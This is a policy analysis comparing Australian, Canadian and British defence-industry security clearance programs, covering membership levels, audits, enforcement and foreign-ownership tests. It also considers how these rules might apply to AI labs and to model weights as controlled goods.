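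Even at Entry Level, a firm must keep registers of security incidents, contacts with foreigners and overseas travel by cleared staff, and it must tell the Department of Defence when it engages foreign nationals. A small machine shop could do this easily, but an AI lab that recruits worldwide would have much more to report. The department's *Requirements of a DISP Member* also bars members from storing or processing Defence data in jurisdictions where foreign governments have mechanisms to access it. Read literally, this would rule out most overseas data centres, since most governments can compel a company to hand over data.

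Firms can hold different levels in different domains because classified work does not always need every kind of protection. A consultancy, for example, may need cleared staff but no secure building. Defence's most sensitive projects, called Special Access Programs, also use split levels. According to the Department of Defence's *Changes to DSPF Principle 16 and Control 16.1*, a participating firm must hold Level 3 in governance and personnel and meet any extra controls the program imposes.

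Governance is the exception, because its level must equal the highest level the firm holds in the other three domains. Defence does not explain this rule, but it probably exists because the same managers supervise all four domains. If a firm had SECRET-cleared staff but only Entry Level governance, it might have nobody qualified to supervise them.

The Department of Defence accepts a letter of endorsement as proof that a firm needs a higher membership level. The letter can come from the official who is about to engage the firm or from a contractor that wants the firm as a subcontractor.

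### Two software firms compared

Suppose a software firm has ten engineers on a SECRET project, all working at a Defence base on Defence computers. Unless the contract requires membership, the firm may not need to join DISP, because work done entirely on Defence premises and equipment is exempt.

Without membership, however, the firm cannot sponsor its engineers' clearances and must rely on somebody else to do so. If it joins to sponsor them itself, it needs Level 2 in personnel and therefore Level 2 in governance, but it can stay at Entry Level in the other two domains.

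A competitor that wants to do the same work in its own office, on its own SECRET network, needs an accredited site where staff can receive, handle, store and destroy SECRET material. The network must also be accredited, with its servers in a room that meets Defence's physical security rules, and the company needs a register of its classified documents.

| Domain | Firm working only on Defence premises, if it joins to sponsor clearances | Firm running its own SECRET network |
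|---|---|---|
| Governance | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Personnel | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Physical | Entry | Level 2 |
| Information and cyber | Entry | Level 2 |

On Defence's website, the exemption covers staff who work inside Defence facilities *or* on Defence networks, but the policy requires both. A firm whose engineers use Defence laptops in the firm's own office would therefore be safer following the policy, which is the governing document.

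Higher levels also take longer to obtain. Officials told a parliamentary inquiry in late 2022 that most Entry Level and Level 1 memberships took under three months, while those at SECRET and above took six to twelve months, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP*. An August 2025 guide from the Department of Defence gives a general range of 90 to 180 days for all applications.

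Level 2 requires at least one accredited site and at least one accredited network, so some of a firm's buildings and computers may not be fit for SECRET material. The Entry Level cyber rules cover only the corporate systems the firm uses to correspond with Defence. As with a British clearance, the cluster that trains an AI lab's commercial models could remain outside both the accreditation requirements and the cyber rules.

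### The Chief Security Officer and the Security Officer

Every member must appoint a Chief Security Officer, a director or senior executive with the power to set policy and direct resources, who answers to Defence for the firm's security. A Security Officer does the daily work of writing security plans, training staff, reporting incidents and looking after people with clearances. Both must be Australian citizens and take a Defence training course when the firm applies and every three years afterwards.

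One person can be both Security Officer and Chief Security Officer, which helps small firms. But on Defence's online portal, the Security Officer drafts each submission and the Chief Security Officer checks and declares it. If one person does both jobs, nobody else in the firm has to check the work.

The clearances that security officers need depend on their firm's level. In Australia, a Baseline clearance covers PROTECTED material, Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) covers SECRET, and Negative Vetting 2 (NV2) covers TOP SECRET. Since September 2024, Defence's policy has made explicit that a Chief Security Officer at a Level 3 firm needs NV2. Security Officers with limited duties at such a firm can hold a lower clearance if the firm documents their roles.

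Sponsorship means asking the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency to check a person and managing that person afterwards. A Security Officer needs at least NV1 to sponsor anyone, and cannot sponsor a clearance above their own or above what the firm's level allows. An officer with NV1 at a Level 1 firm can therefore sponsor only Baseline clearances. The officer must watch for changes in the behaviour of sponsored staff and withdraw sponsorship from anyone who no longer needs a clearance.

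No firm can sponsor Positive Vetting, a clearance above NV2, on its own authority. A Level 3 firm needs written endorsement from an official at Senior Executive Service Band 3, usually a deputy secretary, or an equivalent military officer before it obtains a Positive Vetting clearance. It needs the same endorsement before Defence accredits a TOP SECRET network or a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room built for especially restricted intelligence. The endorsement seems to be required for these steps rather than for Level 3 membership itself, so a firm whose NV2-cleared staff work only at Defence sites might never need it.

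### Entry checks, annual reports and audits

Before Defence admits a firm, it runs an Entry Level Assessment to confirm that evidence supports the claims in the firm's application. Despite the name, the assessment applies to all four levels.

The Department of Defence's supervision of members starts with an Annual Security Report, which each firm must submit within ten business days of each anniversary of its membership. Under the policy, the firm's board or its equivalent must agree to the report. Defence's factsheet is stricter and specifies an Australian board made up of Australian citizens. If Defence enforces that wording, the Australian subsidiary of an American AI company would need a local board of Australian citizens to approve its report.

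Defence then chooses some members, according to risk, for an Ongoing Suitability Assessment, which is a desk audit of documents. In the more demanding deep-dive audit, auditors interview security, personnel and IT staff, read the firm's plans and registers, and inspect its premises. Members must cooperate with both kinds of audit and carry out the recommendations by an agreed date. They must also report security incidents within 24 hours of learning of them.

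### From informal resolution to termination

When a firm doesn't meet its membership requirements, Defence first tries to resolve the problem informally. If that fails, it can give formal advice, order specific fixes and ask for evidence of them, or impose extra reporting and monitoring. It can also limit the firm to certain membership levels, downgrade it, suspend it, terminate its membership or invoke breach clauses in its contracts. Defence has also launched a Return to Compliance Program for firms with continuing problems.

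Suspension and termination have much the same immediate effects. The firm can no longer receive classified material, keep Defence's classified material or sponsor clearances, and its security officers lose their Defence-sponsored clearances. Because this can stop work that the armed forces rely on, the branch that runs DISP must consult the officials managing the firm's contracts before it suspends, terminates, limits or downgrades the firm's membership.

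Australia protects firms against wrong decisions better than Britain does. Officials must give a firm a reasonable opportunity to reply in writing before they refuse, limit, downgrade, suspend or terminate its membership. The firm can then ask Defence for a review. If it is still dissatisfied, it can go to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, or seek judicial review.

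### What the auditors found in 2021

Much of this enforcement system was not operating in practice when the Australian National Audit Office examined it in 2021. Defence had 16,503 active contracts worth A$202.4 billion and did not know which of them required DISP membership. The auditors had planned to test a statistical sample but gave up because Defence could not supply a reliable list.

The auditors looked instead at four large contracts from their earlier audits, all of which required membership. Two of the prime contractors had been members since signing their contracts. The shipbuilder Luerssen Australia became a member nearly three and a half years after it signed a contract for patrol vessels. Another shipbuilder, Austal, had been a member under the old rules since 2001 and was still waiting for approval under the new ones.

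Defence did little to supervise existing members. It had completed deep-dive audits of only four of its more than 650 members, and none of the audits tested whether security controls worked. Only one of the four firms agreed to fix everything the auditors had raised. In June 2021, 27% of the annual reports then due were late. Defence said it analysed the reports it received, but the audit office found no evidence of this.

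Members reported 294 security incidents in the first eleven months of 2020, and Defence classed 172 of them as major. It investigated one, saying no others met its threshold. The number of reports isn't itself a bad sign, because a firm that conceals its incidents would report none. The greater weakness was that Defence did not analyse the reports for patterns or pass them to the officials managing the contracts.

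The most serious evidence came from Defence's own 2019 review of 131 old membership records, which found 13 firms that had been working on projects at SECRET or above without membership or the associated accreditation. Nine still had active contracts, and most of them had been doing the work for between 16 months and five and a half years. By June 2021, only one of the nine had become a member, and five had not applied. Defence had penalised none of them and had signed new contracts with some.

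These cases prove that firms could reach SECRET work without first passing the required check. But the 131 records were unfinished applications, which were more likely to have problems than the other records, so the figures do not show that a tenth of all contractors lacked membership.

An internal review in 2020 found that some Defence managers assumed a university with DISP membership needed no further security checks, even though the DISP office was concentrating its own checks elsewhere.

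### Changes since the audit

Defence agreed to all six of the auditors' recommendations. It told the parliamentary inquiry that DISP had grown from 14 staff and a budget of A$2 million in 2020 to over 80 staff and A$22.6 million in 2021–22. Defence also rewrote its contract templates and added the current sequence of sanctions to its policy. By December 2022 DISP had 1,268 members, and Defence was about to begin removing firms that persistently failed to comply.

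Officials also described about 500 in-depth reviews and 20 to 30 audits a year. This was a large improvement on four audits in total, but the reviews reached only about two-fifths of members each year. The audits reached about 2%, so auditing every member once would take more than 40 years. Defence does prioritise some firms. It started with shipbuilders in 2022 and planned to focus on companies involved in AUKUS the following year.

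Record-keeping was still the program's weak point. Defence was signing about 25,000 contracts a year and still could not identify every existing contract that required membership. Nor could it confirm that its contract managers had completed their training. In June 2023, the Parliament of Australia's *Report Tabled* (2023) announced a report by the defence subcommittee, which concluded that a risk-based program could not be robust with such limited data. The subcommittee asked Defence to report within six months on a new membership database, which Defence expected to have working by July 2023.

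The audit office does not appear to have examined DISP again since 2021. The Australian Department of Defence says it aims to strengthen compliance and assurance in 2026, but its current guidance for members does not show how many firms it audits, how many fail or how many it has removed.

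## Canada's two programs: contract security and controlled goods

Public Services and Procurement Canada runs both the Contract Security Program (CSP) and the Controlled Goods Program (CGP). A firm's duties under the CSP come from its contracts and from a security agreement signed during screening, while its duties under the CGP come from an Act of Parliament that applies even to firms that have never dealt with a government.

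### What a Canadian clearance allows

A Canadian facility security clearance certifies an organisation, whereas a British Facility Security Clearance certifies a building. The Canadian clearance alone does not allow a firm to keep classified documents in its office. Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020), the firm needs a further approval, called a document safeguarding capability, to store them, and another after that for its computers.

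| Approval | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Designated organisation screening | Contracts at Protected A and B, and screening of the staff who will work on them | Up to 2 years, renewable |
| Facility security clearance | Contracts at CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and clearances for the staff who will work on them | Up to 1 year, renewable |
| Document safeguarding capability | Keeping protected or classified material at one site | One contract |
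| Information technology authorisation | Storing, processing or sending that material electronically | One contract |
| Production capability | Building, repairing or modifying protected or classified products | One contract |

Protected C material requires enhanced screening on top of the designated organisation screening.

Suppose an AI lab wins a contract to adapt a model for reading SECRET reports. If its engineers work in a government building on government machines, the lab needs a facility clearance and the engineers need personal ones. If the lab wants to train the model on its own servers, inspectors must first approve the site for storing SECRET documents. They then inspect the computers and decide whether to authorise them for that contract. The lab might have to repeat both steps for a second contract, even one at the same level, because approval does not carry over automatically.

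Inspectors approve the premises and computers after the government awards the contract but before sensitive work begins there. A small firm therefore doesn't have to build a secure room for a contract it might lose, but the government can end up with a signed contract and a supplier whose building isn't ready. Britain avoids this by reviewing the site first. The firm pays for whatever the inspectors require. Officials list the security requirements in a checklist attached to the tender, and the manual advises firms not to sign until they understand what meeting them could cost.

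### Security officers and subsidiaries

Every cleared firm appoints a company security officer, who must be an employee based in Canada and normally a Canadian citizen. The officer holds a clearance as high as the firm's. The officer ensures that the firm meets each contract's security terms for the life of the contract, and requests screening for employees who need it. An officer who requests screening for someone with no valid need puts their own clearance at risk. Public Services and Procurement Canada treats a firm as non-compliant if it does not immediately replace an officer who leaves.

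Employees who handle Protected A and B material need reliability status, which requires five years of verifiable background and usually lasts ten years. Secret and Top Secret clearances require ten years of background. A Secret clearance lasts ten years and a Top Secret clearance lasts five. Reliability status and clearances belong to the firm that requested them, so employees lose theirs if the program revokes the firm's clearance.

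The program treats each subsidiary as a separate legal entity that needs its own screening and security officer. A group with several cleared subsidiaries can add a corporate officer to oversee them all, but each subsidiary still needs its own officer. When a subsidiary stores classified material, its parent must either hold a facility clearance at the same level or accept formal exclusion from the material. The Canadian subsidiary of an American AI company could therefore adapt a model with secret Canadian data and be unable to send the result to its head office. The program also evaluates foreign ownership before granting any clearance.

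Inspectors may visit a cleared firm at any time, with or without notice. If they find a serious problem, the program sends a suspension letter with its reasons, and the firm has 30 days to reply. During the suspension, employees normally keep their clearances, and the government customer decides whether existing work continues. If the reply does not resolve the matter, the program revokes the clearance and recommends that customers end the firm's contracts. The grounds include staff seeing classified material without clearance, but also administrative lapses such as failing to update contact details so that officials cannot reach the firm. Canada gives reasons and offers recourse, which makes its procedure fairer than Britain's.

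### Registration triggered by technology

The Government of Canada's *Defence Production Act* (1985) makes it a crime to knowingly examine, possess or transfer a controlled good without being registered in the CGP or exempt from registration. "Transfer" includes disclosing the good's content in any manner, so emailing a drawing counts as a transfer, just as shipping a part does. A registered firm also commits an offence if it knowingly lets an unregistered outsider examine a controlled good.

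A firm can be required to register with the Controlled Goods Program even if it has no contract. A start-up that designs a military drone with its founders' savings must register before it has a customer. A machine shop that receives drawings of a missile part from a private buyer must also register. *How do I get a security clearance to examine, possess, or transfer*, guidance from the Canadian Commercial Corporation, the government's export contracting agency, adds that a firm must register before it receives tender documents containing controlled goods or applies for an export permit.

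The Government of Canada lists controlled goods in a schedule to the Act. They are:

- goods of American origin that count as "defense articles" under US arms-export rules
- goods made anywhere from American technical data that those rules control
- most of the weapons, military vehicles, electronics, software and technology in Group 2 of Canada's export control guide, the munitions list
- certain space, propulsion and radiation-hardened equipment from Group 5
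- missile systems and related technology from Group 6

The schedule generally leaves out Group 1, which covers dual-use items (commercial technology that also has military uses), although cross-references in the space entries bring in some parts of it. The omission matters for AI because a government that wanted to control a commercial model would most naturally put it on a dual-use list.

Federal and provincial employees acting in good faith in the course of their duties do not need to register. In 2006, guidance from the Controlled Goods Directorate, the office then in charge, also described exemptions for US government officials and employees of American businesses.

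### What registered firms must do

Registration is free, but compliance may cost money, according to the Government of Canada's *Register in the Controlled Goods Program*. The firm submits an application and security assessment forms, and the minister can refuse the application based on a security assessment. A successful applicant receives a certificate that states the conditions under which it may handle controlled goods. The certificate was valid for up to five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Register to examine, possess or transfer controlled goods*, which was archived in 2016.

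The firm must appoint a designated official, who assesses employees and makes the decision, whereas a CSP security officer asks the government to screen an employee and the government decides. Under the 2016 version of the Government of Canada's *Guideline for designated officials*, officials who considered someone a high risk were to refer that person to the program for further assessment, and to consider its recommendation before deciding how much access to allow. They also verified information about temporary workers, international students and visitors.

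This is close to the in-house clearance that the draft SL5 standard proposes for AI labs, except that a Canadian firm can ask the government for help with difficult cases. The firm can move quickly, and the government doesn't have to vet every engineer in the defence supply chain. But a firm short of engineers has a reason to judge them leniently.

Registered firms also write a security plan, report security breaches and accept inspections. The Act lets inspectors enter any place at a reasonable time, question people, copy documents and remove controlled goods until they are satisfied. Inspectors can also order whoever is in charge of the site to take measures the inspectors consider appropriate. These powers come from statute and apply even to a company with no government customer, whereas British security advisors visit a supplier because it agreed to their visits in order to win classified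 work.

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unregistered handling or an unlawful transfer, on indictment (the procedure for serious cases) | C$2 million and 10 years in prison |
| The same offence on summary conviction (the simpler procedure) | C$100,000 and 2 years in prison |
| Other breaches of the Act or regulations | C$25,000 and 12 months in prison |

Each day an offence continues counts as a separate offence. Directors and officers who authorised or acquiesced in an offence are personally liable, even if nobody prosecutes the company.

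The word "knowingly" limits what these penalties can do about espionage. An employee who sells a controlled file to a foreign buyer faces ten years in prison. A firm that loses the same file to hackers has not knowingly transferred it, so it would probably face only the lesser penalties, and only if it breached the regulations, for example by failing to carry out its security plan. It could avoid those penalties by proving due diligence. It might still lose its registration, which would probably hurt a defence manufacturer more than a C$25,000 fine.

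### The link to American arms-export rules

So much of the schedule covers American goods because Canada wanted to keep its exemption from some American export licence requirements. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require an American company to get a State Department licence before it sends a defence article or its technical data abroad. Section 126.5, known as the Canadian exemption, waives the licence for many unclassified items going to Canada for use there. The Canadian recipient generally has to be registered under the Defence Production Act. The exemption does not cover classified items or various sensitive technologies, including missile technology.

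The United States narrowed the exemption in 1999 out of concern that American technology was reaching other countries through Canada. Parliament responded the following year with *Bill S-25*, which added the registration regime and its penalties to the Defence Production Act. The United States restored much of the exemption in 2001, the year the Controlled Goods Regulations became law. Registration is therefore commercially valuable even to a firm that doesn't sell to the Canadian government, because it gives the firm quicker access to American designs and customers.

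Canada gave up some control in return. The schedule defines American defence articles by reference to ITAR "as amended from time to time". If the State Department adds an item to its munitions list, American versions of that item become controlled goods in Canada without any decision by the Canadian government.

### Whether software, AI models or weights could count

Software can be a controlled good. The Government of Canada's *Group 2 Schedule guidance* (2025) goes through each entry on the munitions list, and several could cover an AI system built for military use. None of the software or technology entries mentions AI models or weights, so whether a model is a controlled good depends on what it is for.

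| Type of software in the schedule | AI system that would probably count | AI system that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations | A model adapted to break into enemy air-defence networks | A commercial coding model that can also find software flaws |
| Specially designed for military use in simulating operations | A model trained to play out battles for a general staff | A general model that can discuss military history |
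| Specially designed for military use in command, communications and intelligence | A system that turns sensor reports into orders for units | An office assistant that a headquarters uses for email |
| Specially designed or modified so that uncontrolled equipment can do the military job of controlled equipment | A model that makes commercial drones attack as a swarm | Navigation software for delivery drones |

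Nearly all of a frontier lab's commercial models fall in the right-hand column, because the lab did not specially design or modify them for a military purpose. A model's capabilities alone do not decide which column it falls in, so a commercial model might be better at hacking than any purpose-built military tool and still be outside the offensive cyber entry. That entry also excludes non-military vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

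One entry is worded more loosely. It covers software "for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons" and does not require special design or military use. It more plausibly covers only programs written for that purpose. Read literally, it might also cover a general model, which can roughly estimate how far a blast would spread, but it would then cover spreadsheets too, and officials are unlikely to want every spreadsheet owner to register.

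A lab is most likely to create a controlled good by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data. The cyber entry includes the word "modified" as well as "specially designed", so a lab that fine-tuned its commercial model for a military hacking unit would have made controlled software. Everyone in Canada who handled the fine-tuned version would need authorisation under a registration, but the original commercial model would stay uncontrolled.

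There is also some doubt about whether weights alone are software, a term that was not written with neural networks in mind. Export control lists commonly define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. Weights are numbers that do nothing until code runs them, so a lab's lawyers could argue that a file of weights contains no instructions. The argument would be weaker if the weights were packaged with that code. The schedule separately controls "technology" required to develop, produce or use a controlled good. That term was not written with neural networks in mind either, but weights might count as technology if they served a particular weapon.

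### How Canada could add model weights

Cabinet can amend the schedule by regulation, without a new Act, if the minister responsible for the program and the foreign minister jointly recommend it. The government could also add an entry to the munitions list in the export guide. The schedule's last listed amendment is from 2014, but the 2025 guidance uses the current export guide's text, which suggests that new munitions entries carry over unless the schedule excludes them.

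The third way is for the US State Department to put frontier model weights on its munitions list. American-made weights would then immediately become controlled goods in Canada, and most of the leading labs are American. Controls under the separate US rules for commercial and dual-use exports would not have this effect, because the schedule refers only to ITAR.

A Canadian entry would have to name weights expressly and say which ones it covers. The schedule already uses technical thresholds, such as a melting point above 1,300 °C for some radar covers, so a threshold for the computing power used in training would fit. But it would go out of date quickly, because within a few years better algorithms would probably let a developer match a controlled model while staying below the threshold. A test of dangerous capabilities would last longer but would be harder for a firm to apply to its own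 model.

The entry would also need an exception for weights that a developer has already published, and a rule for remote use. Chatbot customers receive answers and never hold the weights. But the Act defines transfer broadly enough that a cautious lab would want written confirmation that remote use is not a transfer before it served the public from a Canadian data centre. Cloud companies would want similar guidance, because a company that stores a lab's weights might possess a controlled good and have to register.

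If Canada did all this, registration would give the state a list of who held frontier weights in Canada, the power to inspect those holders, and a serious criminal charge to bring against insiders who leaked the weights. It would do less against a foreign intelligence service's hackers, because the Act sets no standard for network security and leaves security plans to regulations. The program also covers only what people examine, possess or transfer within Canada, so a lab could stay outside it by keeping its weights in Texas and giving its Toronto office no access to them.

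### The bills of 2026

The government published its defence industrial strategy in February 2026, and the legislation that followed has dealt mainly with procurement. The defence minister, David McGuinty, presented the strategy to the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence in May (*Evidence*, 2026). In his opening statement, he named AI among the dual-use technologies Canada would invest in but did not mention clearances or controlled goods.

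Bill C-31, the spring budget bill, would have given defence procurement to a new minister. According to the law firm BLG's *Bill C-31 proposes major Defence Production Act changes affecting Canadian defence procurement* (2026), it would have left controlled goods with the public works minister. It would also have let the procurement minister request information from any business suited to providing "defence services", a term the bill defined broadly enough to include many technology companies. An AI lab with no defence contract might then have had to describe its facilities and suppliers, but not to protect them in any particular way.

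The government tabled a replacement plan, Bill C-40, on 6 October. *Liberals table bill to make Defence Investment Agency a Crown corporation* (Duggan, 2026) reports that the bill would turn the agency that buys major defence equipment into a state-owned corporation with its own board. *Defence Investment Incorporated* (Lagassé, 2026) finds that Bill C-40 keeps many of the earlier bill's changes to the Defence Production Act. *A New Crown Corporation For A Changing Defence Sector* (Gowling WLG, 2026) says the bill would rename that Act and substantially rewrite it. The minister could exclude bidders on security grounds without giving reasons, and could compel firms to disclose information, with penalties of up to C$2 million per violation.

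It is not yet clear how the rewrite would affect the controlled goods rules. Most of the bill's provisions would take effect only when cabinet chose, so firms that handle controlled goods must follow the existing Act for now.

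## How each program judges foreign owners

Britain, Australia and Canada will all clear firms with foreign owners, but officials first ask how much power the owners have over the firm and whether anything can keep them from its classified information. Most leading frontier labs are American, so a lab's office in London, Sydney or Toronto will usually face these questions.

### Power counts even if nobody has used it

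The UK Ministry of Defence defines FOCI in the usual way, as a foreign interest's power to direct a supplier in ways that may be contrary to national security, whether or not it uses that power. The definition expressly includes indirect power.

Australia has two definitions of foreign ownership, control and influence (FOCI). The Australian Department of Defence's January 2026 policy covers any direct or indirect power over a company's management or operations, "whether or not exercised", and does not mention harm. On that wording, every subsidiary of a foreign company is under FOCI. The department's fact sheet, *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)*, covers only power that could expose classified information, disrupt classified contracts or otherwise damage national security. But it also counts power that the owner cannot yet exercise, which seems to include an investor's option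 to buy a controlling stake next year.

Canada's wording is looser. *Chapter 3* of Public Services and Procurement Canada's Contract Security Manual describes an evaluation of the authority, ownership, control or influence that foreign interests "may have" over a firm. The evaluation is meant to judge whether they could use that influence to reach classified material. The manual doesn't include the phrase about unexercised power, but its evaluation also covers what an owner could do.

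This test is sensible because an owner's good record offers little protection. A parent company that has never interfered with its subsidiary could be ordered to interfere by its own government, or could sell the subsidiary to a less scrupulous buyer.

### Britain's rule for the board

Britain has the most definite rule of the three. At least half of the supplier's directors must be British nationals who legally reside in the UK. If exactly half are, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The UK Ministry of Defence may demand a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the supplier must hold particularly large quantities of classified material.

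The rule applies to every supplier with an FSC, including those with British owners. A London start-up with one British and two American directors would fail it even if its founders owned all the shares. Dual nationals count as British, subject to restrictions not explained in the policy.

Suppose a supplier has three British and three American directors. If they split by nationality over a request from the American parent, the British chair decides. But if one British director sides with the Americans, the parent wins by four votes to two. The rule requires British directors but doesn't require them to be independent of the parent, so the parent could fill those seats with its own British employees. A sole shareholder can also normally replace directors who oppose it.

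The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) can consider more than nationality. It must assess whether the directors are acceptable and satisfy itself that neither the foreign owner nor the non-British directors can exert foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) within the firm. Taken literally, this standard would be very hard for a subsidiary with a single foreign shareholder to meet. In practice ISAC must be accepting some remaining risk, since the policy expressly provides for foreign-owned suppliers.

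The policy also lets a supplier meet the nationality rule through a "UK Management Board" instead of its board of directors. That helps a multinational whose main board sits abroad, but the rule does not specify what powers the management board must have.

To decide whether FOCI exists, ISAC reviews five factors:

- evidence of spying on Britain, whether economic or by a government
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer or of enforcement action
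- the type and sensitivity of the assets the site will hold
- the nature and extent of the FOCI
- how much of the firm a foreign government or other party owns or controls

These factors apply to the supplier, the foreign interest and the foreign interest's government. A company with a good record could therefore be assessed unfavourably because its home country spies on Britain. The ministry does not publish how much weight it gives each factor.

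Suppliers must report, in advance where possible, all changes to the board and any acquisition that will raise a foreign interest's holding to 5% or more of the supplier's stock. They must also report a non-British person's appointment or share purchase if it would let that person influence who works on classified contracts. A 5% shareholder rarely controls a company, so the threshold gives officials an early warning. The government can also review the acquisition under the National Security and Investment Act.

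If the company gets a new owner, its classified contracts transfer only after ISAC and the contracting authority are satisfied that the new owner will protect the material.

### What Australia asks

Australia asks more detailed questions than Britain but has no published rule on the make-up of the board, apart from the requirement that security officers be citizens. Every DISP applicant completes a declaration. The version for upgrades, the Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence* (2023), starts by asking for a chart of parent companies, subsidiaries, joint ventures and ultimate beneficiaries. It then asks about:

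- foreign holdings of 20% or more, and combined foreign holdings of 40% or more
- foreign directors, executives and senior managers
- foreign power to appoint or remove those people
- directors or managers who also hold positions with foreign companies
- foreign contracts worth at least 20% of the firm's revenue
- partnerships and other arrangements with foreign entities that do not involve money
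- debts and obligations to foreign entities above 20% of the firm's net worth
- any foreign source that provides at least 20% of its revenue

Australia's form counts dual citizens as foreign persons, so an Australian-American director must be listed on the declaration. Britain, by contrast, counts a British-American director towards the British half of the board.

New applicants answer similar questions online, but the test for shareholdings is stricter. The older form asks whether any single foreign investor, together with its associates, holds 20%. The Australian Department of Defence's *How to Complete a DISP Membership Application* (2025) instead tells firms to add all foreign holdings together. In its example, four foreign investors with 5% each reach the threshold together. If they were unrelated, they would reach neither threshold on the older form.

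A "yes" prompts requests for more detail but does not disqualify the applicant. Defence then weighs the ownership along with the firm's cyber security, its international supply chains and its dealings with states whose interests conflict with those of Australia or its allies. Defence can refuse membership if it believes admitting the firm would not be in the national interest. The policy assigns every risk, including foreign ownership, to an official according to the risk's severity. An assistant director handles low risks, and the chair of the Defence Security Committee handles extreme ones.

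Defence also gives each member a FOCI rating, which the officials managing its contracts can look up. A firm could therefore gain membership and still lose work because of its owners.

Brennan and Dorman (2026), two lawyers at the Australian firm MinterEllison, warn in *DISP membership* that a company that fails the "FOCI tests" is ineligible whatever its technical abilities. But the public policy gives no pass mark, so a foreign investor cannot work out the result in advance. If somebody buys an existing member, Defence carries out a new FOCI assessment. The buyer will probably also need Defence's written consent under the member's contracts, many of which let Defence terminate if it has not consented.

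### What a foreign-owned firm can offer in Australia

The public DISP policy lets Defence restrict a firm to certain membership levels or require it to fix weaknesses before joining. A firm with a worrying shareholder might therefore get Entry Level membership but not the Level 2 membership it needs for SECRET work. The policy does not list undertakings that would make a foreign owner acceptable.

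The closest thing to a published list is the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Model Clause Bank* (2026). It gives government buyers optional contract clauses on changes of control, ownership, remote access to digital systems and the removal of staff. For high-risk contracts, it adds clauses on investment and decision-making, outside influence and key personnel. A foreign-owned firm could offer Defence similar terms, but Defence would not have to accept them.

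The clause bank also suggests tender questions that go beyond the DISP declaration. One covers foreign laws that might force the bidder to give others access to an agency's information or systems, and another covers whether anybody has ever compelled the bidder to provide information about its services. These questions are useful because a foreign government can give orders to a company without owning shares in it.

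Australia can also impose conditions when it approves foreign investments. The Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB) advises the Treasurer, who decides whether sensitive investments can proceed. According to MinterEllison's *Navigating FIRB rules for national security businesses*, foreign investors generally need approval to buy 10% or more of a company that runs a national security business, such as one with access to classified information. The rule also covers overseas companies that run such a business in Australia.

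DISP membership can be a condition of approval. The Australian Department of Defence tells its contract managers to notify the DISP branch when this happens. The condition is valuable because approval is a single decision, whereas membership brings annual reports, possible audits and a duty to report later changes in ownership. The protection depends on the level of membership, and Entry Level would do little to protect an AI lab's model weights.

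Conditions can also restrict the investor directly. The South Korean group Hanwha waited ten months for approval of its investment in the shipbuilder Austal, compared with a standard period of 30 days. The law firm Holding Redlich understands that the conditions of approval restrict Hanwha's access to sensitive information, set requirements for board appointments and cap future increases in its shareholding.

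### Canada's case-by-case evaluation

In Canada, whether a firm needs a full FOCI evaluation depends mainly on whose secrets it will see. Public Services and Procurement Canada requires one for contracts that involve classified material from NATO or a foreign government, or communications security material such as encryption equipment. The Contract Security Program (CSP) can order an evaluation in other cases. A foreign-owned firm that handles only Canadian secrets might therefore avoid one, although officials still look at its ownership during screening. Canada is probably strictest with allied material because it has promised its allies to protect their secrets.

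Fasken's *It Was Just a Simple Corporate Restructure*, a bulletin for government contractors, says the program examines the corporate structure and the role and location of directors, officers and other decision-makers up the chain of ownership. The program may also require security screening of owners and directors. Each evaluation applies to one contract and remains valid unless the degree of foreign influence changes. A new owner or a reorganisation leads to another evaluation. Fasken warns that even a tax restructuring can affect a clearance, and that firms must notify the program in advance.

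Canada's rule that a parent must be cleared or excluded if its subsidiary stores classified material leaves foreign owners with fewer options than Canadian ones. An American parent cannot obtain a Canadian clearance, because Canada clears only Canadian companies. It would need either an American clearance that Canada recognises or to be excluded. The manual says officials may recommend exclusion "in certain cases", so a parent cannot count on it. The manual also does not describe what exclusion involves. The subsidiary would presumably have to at least keep the material off systems that the parent's staff can reach.

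A Canadian firm can hold a facility clearance even if it is foreign-owned. After an adverse assessment, the program discusses with the firm and the government customer whether any measures could reduce the risk enough. The manual lists no such measures apart from the rule about parent companies. According to Fasken, remedies vary considerably between contractors, and concerns can arise even when the owner is from a close ally such as the United States.

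### One subsidiary in three countries

A hypothetical American AI company owns a subsidiary in each of the three countries. Two sovereign wealth funds from the same Gulf state each hold 4% of the American parent. An American cloud provider holds 15% and rents the parent most of the computers it uses. Each subsidiary has a contract to adapt a model using SECRET documents on its own premises.

| Program | Main questions about ownership | What it might require |
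|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Who sits on the board? Could the parent or a foreign government direct the subsidiary? | At least half the board British and UK-resident, possibly a British majority; security clauses in the contract; reports of ownership changes |
| Australia | Who owns the parent? Which directors are foreign? How much do the subsidiary's money and contracts depend on foreign companies? | Limits on membership level; contract terms on control and access; conditions on any investment that needs approval |
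| Canada | Does the contract involve allied or encryption material? Who makes decisions up the ownership chain? | American clearance for the parent, or its exclusion; other measures agreed for this contract |

In Britain, the parent would probably have to appoint British residents to the subsidiary's board, which technology companies often fill with lawyers and finance staff from head office. If the contract involved a large archive of secret reports, ISAC could ask for a British majority. The published policy does not expressly bar the American parent from the classified project, but the parent's staff would still need clearances and a reason to see the material.

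The Australian subsidiary would have to answer "yes" to several questions because a foreign parent owns all its shares. If the parent also pays for the subsidiary's research, the subsidiary gets most of its revenue from a single foreign source. A loan from head office could exceed 20% of the subsidiary's net worth. These arrangements are ordinary within a corporate group and do not suggest bad intentions, but they give the parent several ways to pressure the subsidiary.

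Canada would have to evaluate the subsidiary if the SECRET documents came from the United States or NATO, and could choose whether to do so if they were purely Canadian. In both cases, the parent would need a clearance or an exclusion because the subsidiary would store classified documents. Exclusion would be awkward for an AI lab because the subsidiary would need its own systems and people to run them, while AI researchers usually share code, computing clusters and support staff across offices.

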